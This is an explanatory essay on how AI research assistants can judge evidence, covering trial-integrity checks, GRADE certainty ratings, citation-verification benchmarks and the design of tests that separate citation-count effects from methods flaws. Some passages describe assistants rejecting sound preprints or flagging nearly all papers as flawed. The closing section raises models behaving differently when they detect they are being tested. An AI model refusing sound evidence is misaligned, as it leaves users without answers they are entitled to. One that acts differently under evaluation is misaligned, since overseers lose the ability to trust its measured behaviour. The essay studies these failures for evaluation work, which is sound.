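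Reviewers rate each of these four areas as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, then rate the whole trial at least as severely as its worst area. They do not use a formula to convert the answers into a rating, and one bad answer does not automatically mean serious concerns. Reviewers leave out trials with serious concerns. They keep those with some concerns but repeat the analysis without them to see whether the result changes.

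In the example, the retraction is enough to exclude trial C. Two of trial A's seven papers give different numbers of dropouts without explaining why, so trial A gets "some concerns". Trial B, described in the least cited of the twelve papers, raises no concerns and is the most trustworthy of the three. The estimate is 4.5 mm Hg with trials A and B, and 3.0 (0.1 to 5.9) with trial B alone.

GRADE is a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is, from high through moderate and low to very low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, start randomised trials at high and other studies of treatments at low. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering the rating, which the assistant can apply to trials A and B:

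| Reason to lower the rating | Judgement in the example | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Both trials hid who received the supplement, and few people dropped out | High |
| Indirectness (evidence about other people, treatments or outcomes) | Both trials match the claim | High |
| Inconsistency | The results differ, but their intervals overlap widely | High |
| Imprecision | A fall of less than 3 mm Hg would not justify taking the supplement, and the interval extends below 3 | Moderate |
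| Publication bias | Both trials are small, the manufacturer paid for trial A, and trial D's results are missing | Low |

Each reason requires judgement. I², a common statistic for inconsistency, estimates how much of the variation between trials goes beyond chance. Here it is 50%, which means little with only two trials, even though it sounds worrying. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (2026) recommends inspecting a plot of the results instead.

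If trial A had been at high risk of bias, the assistant would have had to compare its result with trial B's. Guyatt and colleagues advise using only the low-risk trials if they provide substantial evidence and their results differ importantly from those of the high-risk trials. If the results are similar, reviewers should use all the trials and not lower the rating. If most of the evidence comes from high-risk trials, reviewers should usually lower the rating.

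### How the verdict changes

| Method | Evidence counted | Estimated fall (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting papers and citations | Twelve papers | None calculated | The effect is well established |
| Excluding the retracted paper only | Eight papers as eight trials | 5.6 mm Hg (4.6 to 6.7) | Strong support |
| Also excluding preprints and little-cited papers | Seven papers as seven trials | 6.0 (4.9 to 7.1) | Strong support |
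| Weighted score | Nine papers, including the retracted one | 6.1 | Strong support |
| INSPECT-SR and GRADE | Two trials | 4.5 (2.4 to 6.6) | The supplement may work; low certainty |

Structured judgement gives the most defensible answer here, partly because it uses the other two methods where they are appropriate, excluding the fabricated trial and weighting the rest by precision. A developer could improve the other methods by grouping the papers first, but would still have to justify the cut-offs and points.

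Structured judgement also has weaknesses, including the time it takes. People who tested INSPECT-SR needed a median of 45 minutes per trial. Almost all of them thought their ratings were reasonable, but this does not show that the ratings were right.

Different reviewers can also reach different ratings. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that set the threshold for rating a study as high risk at one, two and three failed items. They doubt that anyone can settle which threshold is best, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. Some checklists also include items that GRADE considers under other headings, so a reviewer may penalise the same fault twice.

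A language model can fill in the forms quickly, but its ratings need checking. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models matched the overall ratings in Cochrane reviews for 57.5% or 70% of trials, depending on which version of the question they answered. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports agreement higher than that between some pairs of human reviewers, but lower than the roughly 80% reached by the best pairs. Newer models may do better. Another possible difficulty is that the grades models state can leave out information they hold internally about the strength of evidence, as *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) finds.

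Developers are already automating the whole process. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that extracts trial data, pools the results and applies GRADE's rules. The system assesses four of the five reasons for lowering certainty, but not publication bias, which was one of the two reasons that mattered in the example. An assistant that rates evidence should quote the passage behind each rating, so a person can check the ratings that would change the answer.

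INSPECT-SR is for randomised trials in health research, and GRADE's rules are for clinical evidence. For a claim in another field, an assistant can still ask, in the same order, whether the data are believable, whether the design suits the claim, and whether the separate studies agree, but it should not present the result as an official GRADE rating.

### When an assistant is too suspicious

Strict checks can also make an assistant dismiss sound work. Suppose a user asks whether a new dosing schedule for an antivenom prevents tissue damage after bites from a rare snake. Only two teams study these bites. Two months ago, one team posted a preprint about a randomised trial with 180 patients. The preprint has three citations, two from its own authors.

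The researchers registered the trial before recruiting anyone and published their data, and the assistant gets the same result when it reruns the main analysis. It finds no concerns using INSPECT-SR. Under GRADE, it lowers the rating from high to moderate because the trial is small. The assistant can say that one careful trial supports the new schedule and that no other team has repeated it. The scoring system above would give the trial one point, fewer than it would give any journal article about a different snake, and an assistant that excludes preprints would report that no reliable evidence exists.

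The number of papers on a subject depends on how many people study it. Deng and colleagues found about 499,000 PubMed entries for obesity and about 270 for the protein LRBA. Their collection of 500,000 abstracts contained 24 pieces of evidence on a claim about obesity and genetics and none on a claim that LRBA controls another protein. An assistant that expected the same amount of evidence for both claims would always doubt the claim about the less popular subject.

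A filter can make a collection of papers look better while discarding many useful ones. Suppose 80 of 100 new preprints are sound, and a filter removes 15 of the 20 unsound ones and 40 of the sound ones. The share of sound papers rises from 80% to 89%, but half of the sound papers are lost. That may be acceptable for a question with fifty trials, but for the snakebite question the filter could remove the only trial.

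The harm from a wrong answer also depends on what the user will do with it. A preprint that reports a dangerous side effect is worth mentioning even if it is too weak to establish the danger, because a doctor can easily watch for the problem. A claim that patients should stop taking an effective drug needs much stronger support.

Some warning signs should carry little or no weight. The INSPECT-SR guidance cautions against penalising trials for recruiting fewer people than planned, because this happens to honest researchers. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend asking a trial's authors to explain a discrepancy. An assistant can draft that question for its user, note the concern, and keep the trial in the analysis until the authors reply.

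### What to tell the user

Systematic reviews that use GRADE present their results in a table. HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a forum post about the guidance, explains that these tables give the size of each effect, the certainty of the evidence and the reasons for the rating. Most users of an assistant need the same information in a few sentences. For the supplement, it could write:

> The supplement may lower systolic blood pressure by about 4.5 mm Hg (95% interval 2.4 to 6.6), but the certainty is low. I found twelve papers but only two independent trials that I could use, with 512 people in total. Seven papers analyse the first trial. The second trial, an unreviewed preprint from a separate team, found a smaller fall of 3 mm Hg. I left out a third trial because the journal retracted it for fabricated data. The three reviews include that trial, so I did not use their estimates. I checked every paper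 for retraction, compared the trials' registrations with their results, and searched for contrary findings. I could not check individual patient data, and I could not find the results of another trial that ended three years ago. A trial with about 1,000 people that found no effect would change this conclusion, as would an error behind the first trial's conflicting dropout figures.

The figure of 1,000 comes from calculating how a new trial would change the pooled estimate. If a trial with 1,024 people and the same spread of results found no effect, the estimate would fall to 1.5 mm Hg (0.3 to 2.7). The whole interval would then lie below the 3 mm Hg that would justify taking the supplement. With a statement this specific, the user knows what to look for, whereas "more research is needed" would fit almost any answer.

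One way to define the strength of a judgement is by what would change it. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) rates individual findings from laboratory research this way. Its users accept a high-credibility finding unless equally strong evidence contradicts it, and a medium-credibility finding only if an independent source or a different type of evidence supports it. An assistant can use these definitions for claims outside medicine, where GRADE's starting levels don't apply.

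The assistant should claim only what the checks established. If it found no retraction notice, it should say that rather than call the paper reliable. It should also distinguish "no trial has tested this" from "trials found no effect". When a trial raises concerns, the assistant should describe the discrepancy without suggesting fraud, because INSPECT-SR can't distinguish fraud from a serious honest mistake.

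The report should also list the sources that the assistant excluded, so that the user can question those decisions.

### Checking evidence when it enters the notes

A deep research agent usually condenses each source into notes and uses them to plan further searches. If it checks for retractions only at the end, trial C will already have affected its work. The agent may have accepted a fall of 12 mm Hg as normal and searched for reasons why the fall in trial B was so small. Any explanation it found would stay in the report even if it deleted the reference to trial C.

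Notes also lose information that later checks need. If an agent writes "seven studies found a fall of about 6 mm Hg", a reviewer who sees only this sentence can't tell that the studies share a dataset. Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking a finished report cannot recover missing reasoning and comes too late to stop errors from accumulating. They recommend checking continuously while the agent combines evidence.

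*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does some of this. The agent classifies each new finding as meeting a stated need, repeating the notes, contradicting them, or being unexpected. It rates relevance and credibility separately, each from 1 to 5. If a source is relevant but not credible, the agent keeps it and looks for more authoritative ones. When a new finding contradicts an earlier one, the agent keeps both.

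The researchers tested the agent on 100 research tasks, with a language model scoring the reports. When the agent simply accumulated text instead of sorting its findings, the average score fell from 52.6 to 50.8. It also made only 41% as many searches, because it stopped when its notes looked full. The scores measured the quality of the reports, not whether their conclusions were true, so the experiment is better evidence for organising notes than for any particular credibility check.

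Sorting by content also risks discarding successful replications, because they repeat findings already in the notes. Zhao and colleagues' agent does not add repeated findings. An agent that follows this rule should first check which study a finding comes from, so that it does not discard a new trial as a repeat.

The notes on each source should record which study it belongs to, its retraction status and when that was checked, the passage that supports the claim, and any unresolved concern. The quick checks can run on every source as it arrives, and the 45-minute assessment can follow for trials A and B.

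Some checks are possible only at the end. The agent can't judge whether results are consistent, or whether trials are missing, until it has the full set of sources. It also has to compare the draft with its notes, since "may lower" can easily become "lowers" in a summary. Sources that arrive just before writing need the same entry checks as the rest, because false documents misled research agents most often when they arrived at that stage.

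## Testing a research assistant

A developer who builds these checks into an assistant still has to test whether they work. Most evaluations of AI research reports measure the report's quality and whether its citations match their sources, but not whether the sources are credible.

DeepResearch Bench, a typical benchmark, consists of 100 research tasks. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), it grades a report on coverage, depth, readability and how well it follows instructions, and grades its citations separately. An assistant that accurately quoted a retracted trial could get full marks for that citation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation to the passage in the source and then to the source's reliability.

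### Whether the source supports the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and checked each citation in three ways. Software tested whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's specific facts.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
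|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the claim is correct. The share of supported claims also fell when models searched more. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as "42%". Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. Some of the drop could come from the scoring, because their software treated each citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in a passage.

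The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper mentions. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 queries but consistent with 30 per model. None of the 14 models is among the strongest of late 2026.

These results also depend on how well a language model can check a citation. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this task in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They generated one long report on 25 topics, put errors into about 60% of its claims, and labelled 624 claim-citation pairs. Six models proposed the labels, and a person reviewed all of them.

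By these labels, 98.4% of the links worked, 79.3% of the sources were relevant, and 18.4% supported their claims. These pass rates describe the corrupted report, not the accuracy of any model. The 18.4% is surprisingly low, since about 40% of the claims had no added errors. Many of the original citations apparently did not support their claims either.

The eight models rejected about 86% of the subtlest kinds of added errors and nearly all of the most obvious. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, and price did not predict accuracy. These results come from a single report, so the error rates may differ on other material.

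A strict checker makes an assistant look worse than it is. Suppose 80% of an assistant's citations support their claims, and the checker rejects 30% of the good ones and accepts 10% of the bad ones. It will pass 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%. A tester who has measured both error rates on a sample checked by people can correct for them:

true share = (share passed − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

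Here that is (0.58 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10), or 80%. The support figures from Onweller and colleagues may be too low for the same reason, although they adjusted their checker after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements.

### Whether the source deserves belief

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded the sources themselves. They collected 3,996 web sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions, and had a language model score each from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three measures concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity. The other five are how recent the page is, whether its owner is identifiable, whether its author is identifiable, how reputable its domain is, and how clear its layout is. GPT-5's sources had the highest weighted score, 89 out of 100, and those of the other 11 systems scored between 78 and 83.

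The order of those 11 systems is uncertain. Their average scores are within 0.22 points of one another on the five-point scale, while the AI judge typically differed from human graders by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the measure. These errors partly cancel out over hundreds of sources, but not if the judge consistently favours one kind of page. The researchers also measured the judge's accuracy on the same 45 pages they had used to tune it. One of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

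SourceBench can show that an assistant relies on anonymous or outdated pages. It is less suited to research papers, because three of its measures give higher scores for an accountable owner, a named author and a reputable domain. The fabricated trial C from the supplement example could score well on all three, since it appeared in a journal under its authors' names.

Some evaluations may reward an assistant for favouring much-cited papers. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) ask reviewers whether a tool gives priority to papers with "credibility and impact", as if these were one quality. They used the sheet to test two tools on three survey topics, and found that both cited social media such as Facebook and Reddit.

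### Which failures have a published test

Two more tests are useful in addition to the tests of retraction, repeated evidence and authority cues described in earlier sections. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 well-known retracted articles and, for comparison, 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted. *DRNOISE* (2026) presents 100 research tasks in which two chains of records support the right answer and one planted document contains a wrong one.

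A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no test that varied only a paper's citation count and measured whether a model treated the paper's claims as true, and none that planted papers from predatory journals. Such tests may have appeared elsewhere.

The closest experiment to such a test examined what models choose to read. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers, along with the number of earlier AI agents that had supposedly chosen each one. Chupilkin picked 20 papers of middling appeal and randomly gave half of them a head start of five selections. Agents chose a paper 60% of the time when it had the head start and 14% when it did not.

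This is a very large effect for an arbitrary number. But the number was a count of other agents' choices, not of citations, and an agent that reads a paper may still reject its claims. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) hid citation information from AI agents in one condition of a simulation, but it measured which papers they cited.

| Failure | Published test | What remains untested |
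|---|---|---|
| The source does not support the claim | Onweller and colleagues | Whether the source itself is right |
| The web source is anonymous, outdated or biased | Jin and colleagues | Whether a reputable source used sound methods |
| The assistant uses a retracted paper without a warning | Labenbacher and colleagues; Thelwall | The strongest models of late 2026 |
| The assistant counts one study twice | Krishna and colleagues; Shao and colleagues | How often this happens with ordinary papers |
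| The assistant defers to a source that looks authoritative | Khurana and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | The same full paper under different journal names |
| The assistant accepts a false document over better evidence | *DRNOISE* | False documents that other documents repeat |
| A high count makes the assistant read a paper | Chupilkin | Real citation counts |
| A high citation count makes the assistant believe a paper | None found | The whole question |
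| The assistant relies on a predatory journal without a warning | None found | The whole question |

### A test that separates citations from methods

A tester can measure how citation counts affect a model's beliefs by giving it the same paper with different counts and seeing whether its verdict changes. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the author and university instead. They had GPT-4o-mini review ten papers under randomly assigned names, and it gave the same papers lower quality scores when the listed author was from a less prestigious university.

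A change in the verdict is easier to interpret next to the effect of something that should matter. The test should therefore also vary the paper's methods, which gives four versions of each paper. For a trial of the blood pressure supplement, they could be:

| Methods | 12 citations | 1,200 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: a computer assigned patients to groups at random | Version A | Version B |
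| Flawed: patients chose their own group | Version C | Version D |

The authors, journal, date, results and conclusion stay the same. The model reads one version in a new session and answers yes or no to whether the paper is good evidence that the supplement lowers blood pressure. If A, B, C and D stand for the share of papers that the model accepts in each version, then

citation effect = [(B − A) + (D − C)] / 2

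method effect = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

Suppose the model accepts 70% of papers in version A, 76% in B, 40% in C and 50% in D. The citation effect is 8 percentage points and the method effect is 28, so a hundredfold difference in citations changed the acceptance rate 29% as much as a serious flaw did. Since citation counts barely predict whether a finding will replicate, a good assistant should have a citation effect near zero and a large method effect.

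Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a language model to edit sound papers so that a result no longer supported the conclusion, for instance by shrinking a large improvement to a marginal one. These flaws had no significant effect on the reviews that AI systems wrote. A tester should therefore confirm that specialists notice each flaw used in the test, and ask the model about it directly in a separate session. If the model can't find the flaw even then, and the flaw has little effect on its assessment of the paper, the cause is a lack of skill rather than deference to citations.

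The test also needs several controls:

- A version without a citation count shows whether a high count raises acceptance or a low count reduces it.
- A version that presents the same number as a catalogue number shows whether any large number would have the same effect.
- Harmless edits, such as the British spellings and moved tables that Dycke and Gurevych used, show how much the verdict changes when nothing important does.
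- Unfamiliar papers stop the model from using what it remembers. GPT-4o-mini named the real authors of six of the ten papers in the study by Howell and colleagues until they altered the titles and abstracts. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) goes further and includes generated papers that no model can have seen in training.

A similar test would work for predatory journals. The tester would replace the citation count with a record showing that the journal is on an approved list, on a suspect list or on neither. They would then place the paper among an assistant's search results. The tester would invent the journals and lists to avoid accusing a real publisher. They should count how often the assistant warns its user, and how often it rejects a sound paper only because of the journal.

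### How many papers the test needs

In the example, the higher citation count raised acceptance of flawed papers from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, with different papers for each count, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

papers per count. A slightly stricter formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530.

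The tester needs fewer papers if each one appears with both counts, because some papers are more convincing than others whatever their citations. If c is the share of papers whose verdict differs between the two versions, and d is the net change (here 0.10), the number of papers is

n = [1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²)]² / d²

| Papers whose verdict differs | Papers needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | 116 |
| 25% | 194 |
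| 50% (verdicts on the two versions are unrelated) | 390 |

Some verdicts will change by chance. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), when a system answered the same question again, its decision about citing a particular document changed in 15% of 120 cases. If verdicts on papers change as often by chance, a net shift of 10 percentage points would bring the share of changed verdicts to about 25%, so the tester should plan for at least 194 papers, or 776 answers with four versions of each paper.

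Running each version several times reduces this noise but doesn't replace testing on new papers. Howell and colleagues collected 402,500 responses, all about the same ten papers, so their results are precise for those papers but may not hold for others.

Citations may have an effect even if the test result is not statistically significant. With 390 different papers per citation count, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the real effect could be 5 points even if the measured effect is zero. Ruling out an effect of that size requires a larger test.

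### How such tests can mislead

Tests that use famous cases partly measure memory. Thelwall tested three models without search on retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online, and they still recognised only 12% to 18% of them. All three models recognised the same 14 articles, when at most about one would be expected by chance. They had probably learned about the same well-known cases, so they would presumably do worse on obscure ones. The comparison set also included, by mistake, three retracted articles with "RETRACTED" in their titles, and the models identified these in eight of nine answers. A tester should therefore use recent, little-known retractions and remove the label from the title, unless the aim is to check whether the model reads it.

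A model can also pass a test by flagging every paper as flawed. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals. It would have scored almost 100% on a test made up entirely of flawed papers, but a manual check of 30 articles found only two in which the alleged errors were plausible.

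In the crossed test, such a model would have a citation effect near zero, which looks ideal, but its method effect would also be near zero, so the tester should always report both. This matters even more if a developer uses the test for training, because rewarding an assistant only for catching bad papers would teach it to reject good ones too. Leung and colleagues similarly warn that overly strict citation checkers could train models to hedge too much or cite too little.

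If the assistant writes a report instead of answering yes or no, a judge has to decide whether the report accepts the claim. An AI judge with the error rates from the earlier example, 30% and 10%, would shrink a real difference of 10 points to 6, and the tester would need almost three times as many papers to detect it. The citation count could also influence the judge, so the tester should remove it from the report before the judge reads it. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts from each of the four versions.

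A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The instructions in Chupilkin's experiment explained what the selection counts meant, which may have suggested to the agents that the counts were important. A more realistic test would use a question that a real user would ask, put the citation count in an ordinary search record, and include several other papers. The tester can also check the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, though a model may detect one without mentioning it.

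The tester should not simply discard the answers in which the model mentions a test. The model may mention one more often when a version has an odd combination of features, such as an obvious flaw and 1,200 citations. Discarding those answers would mean the groups no longer contained versions of the same papers.
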